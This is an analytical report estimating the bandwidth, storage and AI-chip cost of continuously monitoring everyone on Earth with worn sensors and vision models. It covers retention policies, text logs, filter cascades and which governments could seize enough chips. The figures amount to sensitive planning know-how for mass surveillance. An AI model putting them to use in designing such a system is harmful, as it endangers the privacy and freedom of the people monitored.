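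In the medium scenario, ordinary use of AI devices falls far short of continuous monitoring. The scenario assumes that 7 percent of subscribers use AI glasses for 28 minutes a day and 43 percent use an AI assistant on their phones for 10 minutes. Including cloud gaming and AI companions, the average subscriber would stream for about seven minutes a day, compared with the 1,440 minutes required for the full-video grade.

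Ericsson sells network equipment, so it has an interest in predicting a shortage that new equipment would solve. Its description of current networks is easier to trust. It says that operators design networks to serve 95 percent of users adequately, that users at the edges of cells already get very low upload speeds, and that nobody has built networks for devices that transmit all the time. Operators could add masts, frequencies and better antennas, but they would have to do it in every neighborhood. Ericsson expects the next generation of mobile networks, 6G, to cover only 20 percent of the world's population by the end of 2032.

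Crowds would be harder still, because fifty thousand people in a stadium or at a demonstration would need to upload 50 gigabits per second from a few city blocks. A government would probably care more about watching people at a demonstration than asleep at home, but the video would be most likely to freeze at the demonstration. Processing the recordings on the device and transmitting only results or selected clips would avoid most of this load.

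Long-distance cables are less of an obstacle. International internet capacity is 2,259 terabits per second, according to the research firm TeleGeography's figure in ServerNews' *Международная пропускная способность интернета достигла 2259 Тбит/с* (2026). That is 28 percent of the 8 petabits per second that everyone's video would need, but most of the video would not have to cross a border. Each country or large city could store and interpret its own recordings and send only the results abroad. International capacity has also been growing by 23 percent a year, and at that rate it would reach 8 petabits per second in about six years.

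### People out of range

According to ITU, 97 percent of the world's population lives within reach of at least a 3G network, which leaves 240 million people without coverage. Newer 5G networks reach 86 percent of people in high-income countries but 4 percent in low-income ones. ITU (2025) notes that many low-income countries still rely mainly on 3G. These countries could not currently send full video over their mobile networks.

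Even the 97 percent figure overstates the coverage available for continuous monitoring, because it is based on where people live. A herder or fisherman may live within range of a mast but work all day where there is no signal.

Satellites could fill the gap for the location grade. Positions from 240 million people would take about 60 megabits per second, not counting addressing data, which is less than many home connections can download. Audio would take nearly 4 terabits per second. Video would take 240 terabits per second, about a tenth of the world's international internet capacity, and small, battery-powered transmitters would have to send it up to the satellites.

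A sensor could also save its data and upload them when its wearer came back into range. A week of audio takes 1.2 gigabytes and a week of video 76 gigabytes, and both fit on a memory card. But an operator who received Monday's recordings on Friday would be monitoring the wearer retrospectively rather than continuously.

### What phone-call archives were supposed to cost

There are more published estimates for storage than for transmission, and most of the storage estimates concern phone calls. Villasenor assumes that a person spends an hour a day on the phone and that software compresses the sound to 20 kilobits per second. A year of calls then takes up 3.3 gigabytes. At the 2011 price of about 5 cents per gigabyte, storing those calls would have cost 17 cents per person.

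For Syria, with 15 million people over the age of 14, the total was about $2.5 million a year. Iran, with 59 million, would have paid about four times as much. Location data cost even less to store. A year of positions for a million people fitted on disks worth a little over $50.

Villasenor also mentions that Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya captured 30 to 40 million minutes of phone conversation a month. At Villasenor's bit rate, 40 million minutes take up 6 terabytes, which would have fit on two of the $160 hard drives whose price he used.

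Brewster Kahle, founder of the Internet Archive, a digital library, did a similar calculation for the United States after news reports about phone surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA). The Internet Archive's *Cost to Store All US Phonecalls Made in a Year* (2013) assumes 300 minutes of calls per person per month, a figure based on Kahle's own family. Uncompressed telephone sound takes 480,000 bytes a minute. With each two-person call counted once, 315 million people would produce 272 petabytes a year.

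The storage would have cost $27 million at $100,000 per petabyte, roughly what the Internet Archive was paying. Electricity would have added just under $2 million a year, and the equipment would have taken up less than 5,000 square feet. Kahle concluded that neither cost nor technology would prevent such a project.

Kahle's figure is 0.86 gigabytes per person, about a quarter of Villasenor's. The estimates differ because Villasenor assumes six times as much talking and stores each end of a call separately, which makes twelve times as much audio, but compresses it to less than a third of Kahle's bit rate. David Rosenthal (2013), a specialist in digital preservation, cited Kahle's figure when arguing against claims that American intelligence agencies needed a yottabyte (a thousand zettabytes) of storage, of which phone calls would take up a tiny part.

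One reader of Kahle's post objected that storage would be the smallest part of the cost, because someone would have to install recording equipment in every telephone exchange and lay extra lines to carry the calls. Another replied that a few dozen taps on the main lines between exchanges would be enough. Governments have since kept large archives of phone calls, including Israel's archive of Palestinian calls.

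The audio grade is much bigger than any of these because it records continuously. It produces about 73 times as much data per person as Kahle's estimate, even though it compresses the sound to a quarter of the size. It also captures speech before a phone can encrypt it, which a phone tap cannot do.

### Villasenor's forecast and what happened to it

Video was the exception in Villasenor's 2011 paper because keeping all of it at high quality was too expensive. The Chinese city of Chongqing was then installing up to 500,000 cameras for 12 million people, or one for every 24 residents. If each camera sent 3 megabits per second, a year of video would come to 5.9 exabytes, and the disks to store it would cost about $300 million. Villasenor therefore expected cities to keep high-quality video for a short time or low-quality video permanently.

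He expected the problem to be temporary. The inflation-adjusted price of hard-disk storage had fallen from about $85,000 per gigabyte in 1984 to 5 cents in 2011, a tenfold drop roughly every four years. If it kept falling at that rate, Chongqing's bill would be $3 million by 2020, or 25 cents per resident, and storing Syria's phone calls would cost $25,000 a year.

By December 2026, fifteen years after the paper, the same trend would have cut the price more than 5,000-fold, to about one cent per terabyte, or roughly 20 cents for a 20-terabyte drive. Drives of that size still sell for hundreds of dollars, so the forecast was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

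This estimate assumes a round storage price of $20 per terabyte, down from $53 in 2011. That is a fall by a factor of 2.7 in fifteen years, or somewhat more after inflation. At $20 per terabyte, Chongqing's archive would cost about $120 million a year, forty times what Villasenor predicted for 2020. Even at $10 per terabyte, it would cost twenty times the prediction.

Rosenthal (2016) argues that disks stopped improving on schedule because turning a laboratory demonstration into a product becomes harder, and above all more expensive, as a technology approaches its physical limits. In 2008, the manufacturer Seagate planned to introduce heat-assisted recording in 2009, which briefly heats a tiny spot on the disk so that the drive can write smaller magnetic marks. Seagate expected an even denser method to follow in 2013. By 2016, heat-assisted recording was still a year away and its successor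 about five years away.

Prices can also rise. The memory chip shortage that is making phones more expensive would also raise the cost of an archive that used chips instead of disks. If the archive used hard drives, its builders would have to outbid companies that need them for AI data centers.

The failed forecast matters mainly for video, because the case for keeping all of it depended on storage prices that were predicted but never reached. Phone calls and locations were already affordable to store at 2011 prices. At $20 per terabyte, a year of one person's calls costs about 7 cents to store.

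How fast disk prices fall also affects the cost of keeping recordings permanently. Suppose an operator replaces its disks every four years. If prices fell tenfold between replacements, the second set would cost a tenth as much as the first, the third a hundredth, and all future replacements together 11 percent of the original purchase. If prices stay flat, every replacement costs as much as the first set, so the total grows without limit.

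### Disks and tape for eight billion people

The table shows what the drives alone would cost at $20 per terabyte, with a single copy of everything.

| Grade | One year's recordings | Cost of drives | 30 days' recordings | Cost of drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 8 petabytes | $160,000 | 0.65 petabytes | $13,000 |
| Audio | 0.5 zettabytes | $10 billion | 0.04 zettabytes | $0.8 billion |
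| Sampled-image | 2.5 zettabytes | $50 billion | 0.2 zettabytes | $4 billion |
| Full-video | 31.5 zettabytes | $630 billion | 2.6 zettabytes | $52 billion |

Drives also need servers, buildings, electricity and technicians. Kahle's $100 per terabyte was about twice what Villasenor gave for a bare drive less than two years earlier, so doubling the table's figures is a reasonable first correction. Keeping a second copy to protect against failures and fires would double them again.

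Renting storage would cost much more. Rosenthal calculated in 2013 that storing a yottabyte in Glacier, Amazon's service for rarely used data, would cost over $111 trillion a year. At that rate, one year of everyone's video would cost $3.5 trillion a year to store. A buyer this large would build its own data centers or demand a steep discount.

Hard drive production would limit the full-video grade more than money would. Suppose manufacturers ship drives with a total capacity of 2 zettabytes a year, again a round assumption. Storing a year of everyone's audio would take three months of that output, a year of pictures would take fifteen months, and a year of video would take sixteen years. By the time the first year of video was stored, fifteen more years of it would have accumulated. Even if output were twice as high, video storage would fall behind recording from the first week.

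Magnetic tape is cheaper. At an assumed $5 per terabyte, storing a year of everyone's video would cost about $160 billion. Retrieving a recording takes minutes, because a robot has to fetch the cartridge and a drive has to wind the tape to the right place. That delay is acceptable if a machine has already interpreted the recording and nobody is likely to look at it again. But if tape makers ship a tenth of a zettabyte a year, storing even a year of everyone's audio would take five years of their production.

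The worn sensors could store some of the data themselves. A 128-gigabyte memory card holds two years of audio or twelve days of video, and eight billion cards would hold a zettabyte. The operator would fetch a recording only when it wanted one. But anyone with something to hide could destroy their card, and buying eight billion cards during a memory shortage would make the shortage worse.

### Deleting after 30 days

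If the operator keeps recordings for 30 days, each day's recordings overwrite those from a month earlier. The archive stops growing after the first month, at about a twelfth of the size of a year's recordings. For video, that is 2.6 zettabytes, which would fill sixteen months of the assumed drive production. If the drives last five years, replacing them costs about $10 billion a year, compared with $630 billion a year for new drives if the operator deletes nothing.

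A thirty-day limit would therefore shrink the archive from a size the industry could not supply to one it could supply with a large but imaginable expansion. Audio would need so little space that deleting it would save less than $10 billion a year, a small sum for a worldwide system.

Retention periods vary widely and usually depend on law rather than disk prices. Villasenor reports that Toronto kept license-plate data for 72 hours and Washington, D.C., for three years. An authoritarian government has reasons to keep recordings much longer. Longer retention lets the police search further back through a new suspect's calls and journeys. They can also store encrypted messages in case they later find a way to break the encryption.

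*Twenty-First Century Wiretapping*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why agencies tend to keep too much data. When storage is free and analysts are expensive, the cheapest policy is to record everything and sort it later, because deciding what to record takes an analyst's time. This reasoning fits calls and locations well, but not video from eight billion people, which is expensive to store. Continuous monitoring also requires a machine to examine the video anyway, and that machine can select what to keep at the same time.

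### Keeping a text log instead

Once a machine has interpreted a recording, it can save a written log of what happened and delete the recording. A log of everything said near a person and everything the person did would take roughly 200 megabytes a year, or about 545 kilobytes a day. If the person speaks or overhears 50,000 words a day, the transcript takes 300 kilobytes at six bytes per word. A 170-byte note every minute on what the person is doing, about one or two short sentences, adds 245 kilobytes.

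For eight billion people, the log would take up 1.6 exabytes a year. That would fit on 80,000 drives of 20 terabytes, which would cost $32 million, or less than half a cent per person. The log needs about 1/300 as much space as the audio and 1/20,000 as much as the video. Eighty years of one person's life would come to 16 gigabytes. A government could keep such a log on everyone permanently at current storage prices.

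The idea is older than the AI models that would write the notes. In *Evidence that the NSA Is Storing Voice Content, Not Just Metadata*, Schneier (2013) wrote that he had assumed everyone's compressed phone calls were too much data to move and store, but that Kahle's estimate had made him unsure. He believed that if the NSA was analyzing conversations, it was converting speech to text as close to the source as possible. It would then need to keep sound only for foreign languages and for passages the software could not transcribe with confidence.

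A log is much less useful as evidence than a recording. If the software transcribes a name incorrectly, nobody can replay the conversation to check. An investigator can later find out who was standing in the background only if the model included that in the log. Several readers of Schneier's post argued for keeping the audio, because better software could transcribe it again and a transcript omits tone of voice.

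An operator could combine the methods by keeping all video for 30 days and storing the log and a small share of clips permanently. That share would have to be very small, because saving just 1 percent of the video would add 0.3 zettabytes a year, about two hundred times as much as the log.

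## Computing power needed to interpret the recordings

The third premise is that machines can interpret everything the sensors record, quickly and accurately enough to be useful. For the sampled-image grade, multiplying the number of pictures by the list price AI companies charge to examine one gives an estimate of $2.5 trillion a year. Counting the arithmetic instead, and dividing it by what a chip can do, gives about 6 million H100-equivalents, which would rent for around $106 billion a year.

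### The estimate from list prices

Dwarkesh Patel published an estimate in March 2026 that interpreting pictures from 100 million cameras in the United States would cost about $30 billion a year. He assumed that each camera takes one picture every ten seconds, each picture uses 1,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. Each camera would then take 3.15 million pictures a year, using 3.15 billion tokens at a cost of $315. The total for 100 million cameras is $31.5 billion, which agrees with his estimate.

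The number of cameras is reasonable. The court brief by OpenAI and Google employees gives about 70 million for 2018, and ABI Research forecasts 148 million for all of North America in 2030.

Patel's price of 0.01 cents per picture is also reasonable, and may even be high. Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, cites a calculation by the technologist Simon Willison that Google's Gemini model could analyze 68,000 personal photos for $1.68. That is 0.0025 cents per photo, a quarter of Patel's estimate. Stanley also puts the cost of analyzing video with Gemini at roughly 10 cents an hour. Patel's figures imply 3.6 cents an hour for a picture every ten seconds, or 36 cents an hour for a picture every second.

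The estimate counts only the tokens that the model reads. The model also has to write tokens, and AI companies usually charge several times as much for those. A short note every minute would take about 40 tokens, compared with 6,000 tokens of pictures, so it would add only a few percent to the cost. Writing several hundred tokens of reasoning about every picture could more than double the cost.

Patel's cameras watch places, and there is only about one for every three or four Americans. Monitoring people at the sampled-image grade takes one stream per person. At $315 per stream per year, monitoring eight billion people would cost $2.5 trillion a year. The table shows how this total changes with the price per stream.

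| Basis for the price | Per person per year | Eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Willison's price per photo, every ten seconds | $78 | $620 billion |
| Patel's figures, every ten seconds | $315 | $2.5 trillion |
| Gemini video at 10 cents an hour | $876 | $7 trillion |
| Patel's figures, every second | $3,154 | $25 trillion |

### How many tokens a picture needs

A typical vision model cuts a picture into small squares, and a first network, called the encoder, turns each square into a list of numbers. Many models then merge the lists for neighboring squares. The resulting lists are called tokens. In one common design, each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, so 1,000 tokens cover a picture of about 1,000 by 780 pixels.

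The 720-by-480 video in Villasenor's storage estimate would need only about 440 tokens per picture. Enlarging each picture to use 1,000 tokens would add no detail. A picture from a 4-megapixel camera would need about 4,700 tokens. Shrinking it to fit into 1,000 would cut its width and height by more than half, and would reduce the distance at which the camera can capture a recognizable face from about 4 meters to less than 2.

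Patel's 1,000 tokens are therefore more than enough for low-quality video but too few for a good camera. An operator could get around the limit by running separate face-matching software on the full-size picture. That software is much smaller than a general vision model, so it would add relatively little to the total.

### Counting the operations

A model's parameters are the numbers it learned during training. To process a token, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, so the calculation counts only the active ones:

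H100-equivalents = (people × pictures per second × tokens per picture × 2 × active parameters) ÷ (operations per second per H100 × utilization)

A small vision model with 3 billion active parameters uses 6 billion operations to process one token, or 6 trillion for a 1,000-token picture. At the sampled-image grade, monitoring eight billion people produces 800 million pictures every second, and interpreting them takes 4.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second.

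The *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) from the research group Epoch AI rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed with 16-bit numbers. A chip rarely sustains its rated speed, because it often has to wait for data from memory or other chips. At 40 percent utilization, meaning 40 percent of its rated speed, an H100 performs about 790 trillion operations per second.

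The sampled-image grade would therefore need about 6 million H100-equivalents, or one chip for about every 1,300 people. The full-video grade, with ten times as many pictures, would need about 60 million, or one for about every 130 people.

A utilization of 40 percent is plausible because the model would mostly be processing input rather than generating text. It can process all the tokens of a picture together, which keeps the chip busy. When a model generates text, it produces one token at a time and fetches its parameters from memory for each one, so the chip does much less arithmetic per second unless it serves many people at once. If utilization were only 20 percent, twice as many chips would be needed.

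The formula also leaves out the encoder, which in the common design processes four squares for every token it passes on. An encoder with 400 million parameters would perform 3.2 billion operations per token, or about half as many as the main model. Including it would raise the estimate for the sampled-image grade from 6 million to roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, though an operator could offset the increase by using fewer tokens per picture.

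### Why the list price is so much higher

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent per hour in 2024. Rounded to $2, that is $17,520 per chip per year, so 6 million chips cost about $106 billion a year, or $13 per person monitored. An H100 running the small model at 40 percent utilization processes 475 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost 0.4 cents. Patel's list price of 10 cents per million tokens is 24 times as much.

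Part of the difference is profit. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the basic cost of computing at $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt of data-center capacity, and said Anthropic's revenue per megawatt had gone as high as $50 million. Rental prices are consistent with his cost figure. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 draws 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment, so a megawatt powers about 690 of them. At $2 an hour each, they rent for about $12 million a year.

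Anthropic's revenue was therefore three to five times its computing cost. That revenue must also pay for research, training and staff, which the rental estimate leaves out. A company selling a small vision model probably has more competitors and a lower margin than Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable models in the world.

The model behind a list price may also have more than 3 billion active parameters. AI companies rarely disclose the size of their commercial models, and a model three times as large needs three times the arithmetic. Customers also send most of their requests during the day and expect quick answers, so the seller needs extra chips that sit idle at night. A surveillance system would have a much steadier load, especially if it covered every time zone.

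These factors multiply, so none of them has to be very large. A price four times the cost, a model three times as large and half the utilization would together account for the factor of 24. The actual breakdown is unknown outside the companies.

A government that ran an open-weight model on its own chips would pay about the rental figure. One that bought the service from an AI company would negotiate a discount from the list price. Either price could change for an order this large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that hourly chip prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 because supply was tight. That increase would raise the cost of the sampled-image grade from $106 billion to $138 billion, and the operator's own demand would push prices up further.

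### Larger models and more frequent pictures

The number of chips needed is proportional to the size of the model, the number of tokens per picture and the number of pictures. The table gives the H100-equivalents needed for eight billion people, at 40 percent utilization and excluding the encoder.

| Active parameters | Tokens per picture | One picture a minute | One every ten seconds | One every second |
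|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 250 | 0.04 million | 0.25 million | 2.5 million |
| 3 billion | 250 | 0.25 million | 1.5 million | 15 million |
| 3 billion | 1,000 | 1 million | 6 million | 61 million |
| 3 billion | 4,000 | 4 million | 24 million | 243 million |
| 30 billion | 1,000 | 10 million | 61 million | 606 million |
| 100 billion | 1,000 | 34 million | 202 million | 2 billion |

The results differ by a factor of about 50,000, though every row describes a system that someone could reasonably call universal monitoring. Claims that such monitoring is affordable or impossible often depend on an unstated choice of model and frame rate.

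Using a model ten times as large takes as much computing power as taking pictures ten times as often. The better use of chips depends on what the operator wants to catch. More frequent pictures help catch brief events, such as a handover or a blow, while a larger model helps with scenes that are hard to interpret, such as telling a chemistry student's bench from a bomb maker's. An operator could also run the small model on every picture and the large one only on the pictures the small one flags.

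### Transcribing and reading speech

Interpreting speech takes far less computing power than interpreting images. A transcription model with 1 billion parameters that divides each second of sound into 50 slices, and processes each slice like a token, would need 100 billion operations per second of sound. Running it continuously for eight billion people would take about 1 million H100-equivalents, a sixth of the requirement for the sampled-image grade. Renting them would cost about $18 billion a year, or $2.20 per person.

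Recording only the eight hours a day when someone is speaking nearby would cut the requirement to about 340,000 H100-equivalents. Newer designs that use fewer slices per second would reduce it further.

The estimate is again much higher at list prices. If a general model uses 25 tokens per second of audio, at 10 cents per million tokens, a year of uninterrupted audio costs $79 per person, or $630 billion for everyone. Processing only eight hours a day reduces the total to about $210 billion.

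A language model would also have to read the transcripts to interpret them. Fifty thousand words a day is about 67,000 tokens, fewer than the sampled-image grade processes from pictures every 12 minutes. An operator could therefore use a much more capable model. A model with 100 billion active parameters would need about 1.6 million H100-equivalents to read everything that eight billion people say or hear, while a 3-billion-parameter model would need fewer than 50,000.

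Transcribing the audio and analyzing the transcripts with a large model would together take about 2.6 million H100-equivalents. The audio grade would let the operator assess every conversation with a strong model, using less than half the computing power that a weak model needs to analyze the pictures. Conversations are probably also more useful than pictures to a government looking for plots and dissent.

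The quality of the interpretation depends on the quality of the transcripts. People speak thousands of languages, and developers have enough recordings to train accurate transcription models for only a small share of them. Errors are also more likely when speakers switch between languages. More chips would not recover inaudible words, and a larger model reading the transcripts would still have to guess at garbled passages.

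The location grade needs almost no AI chips. Eight billion people produce about 27 million positions per second. If software used a million operations to compare each position with the person's usual movements and with people nearby, the total would be 27 trillion operations per second. One H100 could do that much arithmetic, although the operator would need many ordinary servers to store and look up the positions.

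### One chip for each person

AI companies' plans lend unexpected support to the dedicated-AI grade. TechRadar's *You really want every person to have their own dedicated GPU* reports a CNBC interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that everyone should have a dedicated GPU and that the world would eventually need 10 billion of them. Brockman was describing AI assistants that keep working while their users sleep. The same hardware could monitor those users, and an assistant that handles a person's messages, calendar and purchases would already have access to much of the information a surveillance system would collect.

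Eight billion H100s at the average price of $25,000 in Epoch AI's sales data would cost $200 trillion, not including servers or buildings. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost $140 trillion a year.

Giving each person a separate chip would also waste most of the chip's computing capacity. To generate each token, the chip has to read all the model's active parameters from memory. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so a model with 30 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers could generate at most about 110 tokens per second for one person. At 40 percent utilization, the chip has enough arithmetic capacity for 13,000 tokens per second. When many people share a chip, it can use each read of the parameters for all of them, which brings it much closer to its full capacity.

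A shared pool of chips could therefore do most of what the dedicated-AI grade would do, with fewer chips. According to the table above, a 100-billion-parameter model could process a picture of every person every second with 2 billion H100-equivalents, a quarter of the dedicated total. The remaining 6 billion would be available for reasoning about the pictures, but most people would require little of that reasoning on most days.

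### The world's stock of AI chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates H100-equivalents from manufacturers' specifications for 8-bit operations, and actual performance can differ. The sales figures are also estimates, most of which could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. By May, Epoch AI estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. Because installation takes months, only 12 million to 16 million of those were running.

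The total has since grown considerably. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports Epoch AI's finding that more than 60 very large data centers had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in July, or roughly 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing. That implies a world total of about 44 million, though this figure is rough because some of those sites were still under construction.

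Growth rates point to a similar number. Epoch AI earlier estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that period includes the rush to buy chips after ChatGPT's release. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly 6-fold. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest yearly growth in total 8-bit capacity at 2.6-fold. At that rate, the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 would grow to 52 million by the end of 2026.

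Li's higher figure of 4.6 applies to running AI agents, a task at which new chips have improved more than their rated arithmetic speed suggests. Surveillance would mostly involve interpreting images, which depends more on arithmetic speed, so 2.6 is probably the better guide. The following shares assume a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, a round figure.

| Grade | H100-equivalents needed | Share of the world's stock | Rental at $2 an hour |
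|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Less than 1 | Almost none | Almost nothing |
| Audio, transcribed only | 1 million | 2% | $18 billion a year |
| Audio, with a large model reading the transcripts | 2.6 million | 5% | $45 billion a year |
| Sampled-image | 6 million | 12% | $106 billion a year |
| Full-video | 61 million | 121% | $1.1 trillion a year |
| Dedicated-AI | 8 billion | 160 times the stock | $140 trillion a year |

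Monitoring at the sampled-image grade would have taken 40 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI counted in January. Eleven months later it would take 12 percent, even with no improvement in the model. If the total keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the full-video grade will also need only 12 percent of it by mid-2029.

Epoch AI sees no guarantee that rapid growth will continue after 2026. It reports that companies' yearly spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. The dedicated-AI grade would take just over five more years of growth at the present rate, and spending is most likely to run into economic limits during those years.

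### Who has the chips

Six million H100-equivalents is about as much computing power as the five largest AI developers used together a year ago. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. They used it for all their research, training runs and serving of customers.

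An operator could not just order that many more chips. *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes chip production as a binding constraint because new factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the fast memory they need. Output is still rising, however. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips shipped in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second. Nine months of TPU shipments at that rate would be enough for the sampled-image grade.

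Those chips already have buyers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Jaime Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. The operator of a surveillance system would have to outbid AI companies and their customers, or a government would have to seize the chips. Most of the chips belong to a few owners. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the US government is much better placed to seize them than any other.

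The distribution of AI chips also matters for national systems. At the sampled-image grade, monitoring 340 million Americans would take about 260,000 H100-equivalents, and monitoring 1.4 billion people in China would take about 1.1 million. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. This implies a total of about 2 million, more than half of which would have been needed for monitoring. Many poorer countries have almost no AI chips and would have to send their recordings abroad for interpretation, or wait until the sensors could do more of the interpretation themselves.

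### What small vision models can recognize

The chip counts for pictures assume that a small model is good enough. Developers had to train older surveillance software separately for each category of object it could find. Stanley explains that newer vision models also draw on general knowledge from text, so a model that has never seen a zebra might recognize one from knowing that zebras look like striped horses. A user can ask in ordinary language for a man in a purple shirt carrying a violin case, without the operator having to train a new detector for each request.

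These models can be unreliable. Stanley quotes IPVM, which tested a security company's product based on them and found some results "incredibly impressive" and others "incredibly bad". Stanley also cites researchers who found that most such models have trouble with counting and spatial relationships, sometimes ignore part of an instruction, and sometimes describe things that are not in the picture.

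Video models become much less accurate as videos get longer. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in early 2025, is about the size of the model in the worked example. On EgoSchema, a test with five-option questions about three-minute clips from wearable cameras, Alibaba reported a score of 64.8 percent, compared with about 76 percent for people. On LVBench, whose videos average more than an hour, the model answered 43.3 percent of four-option questions correctly. Guessing would give 25 percent, and people score 94.4 percent. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter version scored 47.3 percent, only four points higher, using 24 times the computing. The company's next generation of small models did markedly better on long videos later that year.

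Both tests are easier than surveillance in one respect, because the question directs the model to what matters. A monitoring system has to detect unusual events that nobody specified in advance. A small model can probably identify that someone is cooking, driving or holding a rifle, but it is much less likely to identify the bag someone picks up at one o'clock as the one a stranger put down at noon.

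Following a bag for an hour requires the model to keep earlier pictures in memory. A model that can take in a million tokens at once has room for 1,000 pictures, which cover less than three hours at the sampled-image grade and 17 minutes at the full-video grade. The chip also has to hold intermediate results for every token. If a small model needs 40 kilobytes per token, an hour of one person's pictures at the sampled-image grade takes up 14 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it could hold the past hour for only about five people, although it can process pictures from 1,300. Giving everyone an hour of visual memory this way would take more than 200 times as many chips.

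Using the model's own notes as its memory would take less computing. Once a minute, the model could read the latest six pictures together with the notes it wrote over the past hour. The pictures are 6,000 tokens and the notes about 2,600, so the computing rises by only 43 percent, to roughly 9 million H100-equivalents, excluding the encoder. However, the model would have no record of earlier details missing from its notes. If the notes from noon omit the bag, the model cannot connect it with the bag seen at one o'clock. Mistakes would also persist. If the model records a camera tripod as a rifle, that error stays in its input for the next hour.

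## Filtering, false alarms and follow-up

The chip counts so far are based on one model examining every picture equally thoroughly. But most pictures repeat the one before, because people sleep for about a third of the day and spend much of the rest sitting at a desk or in front of a screen. An efficient system would use a program that needs little computing power to discard many of these repeats, and leave the stronger model to examine the other pictures. This saves enough computing to change which grades are affordable, but the program will also discard some pictures that matter.

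### Filtering on the device

The simplest filter is a motion detector, which compares each frame with the previous one and drops it if little has changed. *Cerberus* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on footage from fixed cameras on university campuses. The filter kept more than 99.8 percent of the frames that showed something abnormal.

Worn cameras need a more sophisticated filter because the whole picture shifts whenever the wearer moves. *EventHOI* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes one built into prototype smart glasses. A second camera, which draws less than 10 milliwatts, registers only changes in brightness. Software subtracts the changes caused by the wearer's head movements and switches on the main camera if the remaining changes look like hands handling an object. Otherwise the main camera takes one picture every ten seconds.

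In 20 hours of recordings from ten people, this reduced the average rate from one picture a second to 0.42. A vision model's accuracy in describing what the wearers' hands were doing fell by only 1.2 percent. While the wearers watched television, the glasses skipped 80 percent of the pictures.

With the same savings, the world's existing chips could handle the full-video grade. At 0.42 pictures a second for 16 waking hours and one every ten seconds during sleep, the system would interpret 69 percent fewer pictures. It would need about 19 million H100-equivalents instead of 61 million, or 38 percent of the world's stock instead of 121 percent.

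On-device processing would also reduce the load on mobile networks. The prototype uploaded about 130 kilobits per second, roughly an eighth of the full-video rate. At that rate, monitoring would add 150 megabits per second per square kilometer in Ericsson's typical urban area, instead of 1,155. The smaller increase is within the growth that Ericsson's most demanding scenario allows for by 2031.

Filtering also helps batteries last longer. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.7 watts for a small camera board taking one picture a second and 1.1 watts when it also sent the pictures over Wi-Fi. *EgoTrigger* (2025), which uses sound to switch on the camera in smart glasses, estimates 0.77 watts for continuous video. All three figures are below the 2 watts assumed earlier for a worn video camera, but even 1.1 watts would drain the small battery in a pair of glasses in about 40 minutes.

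These savings may not carry over fully to surveillance. The glasses record what the wearer's hands are doing, and their software treats the movements of bystanders as noise. A wearer who stood still and watched a building for an hour would rarely trigger the main camera. An operator would want more triggers, such as speech or an unfamiliar location, and each would make the camera take more pictures.

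*Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes* (2019) proposed filtering video at the camera because earlier systems were designed on the assumption that every camera could stream all its video to a data center. The operator never receives the footage that the filter discards and therefore cannot search it later with a better model.

### The cost of a cascade

A filter cascade runs a cheap model on everything and a costly model only on what the cheap one flags. With two stages, the average cost per picture is

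cost = *C*<sub>cheap</sub> + *f* × *C*<sub>costly</sub>

where *f* is the share of pictures that the cheap model flags.

For the sampled-image grade, running a model with 3 billion active parameters on every picture takes 6 million H100-equivalents, and running one with 100 billion takes 202 million. If the small model flags 1 percent of pictures for the large one, the total is 6 + 0.01 × 202, or about 8 million. The large model then processes only the pictures that seem to matter, and the whole system needs a twenty-fifth of the hardware required to run the large model on everything. Flagging fewer pictures would save little more, because the small model alone accounts for three quarters of the total.

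The formula overstates the saving if the large model also needs earlier pictures, as it would to trace the stranger's bag in the previous section. At 1 percent, the small model flags 86 pictures per person per day. If the large model also has to examine the 60 pictures from the ten minutes before each flagged one, it examines about 5,300 of each person's 8,640 daily pictures. The total then rises to roughly 130 million H100-equivalents, which eliminates most of the saving.

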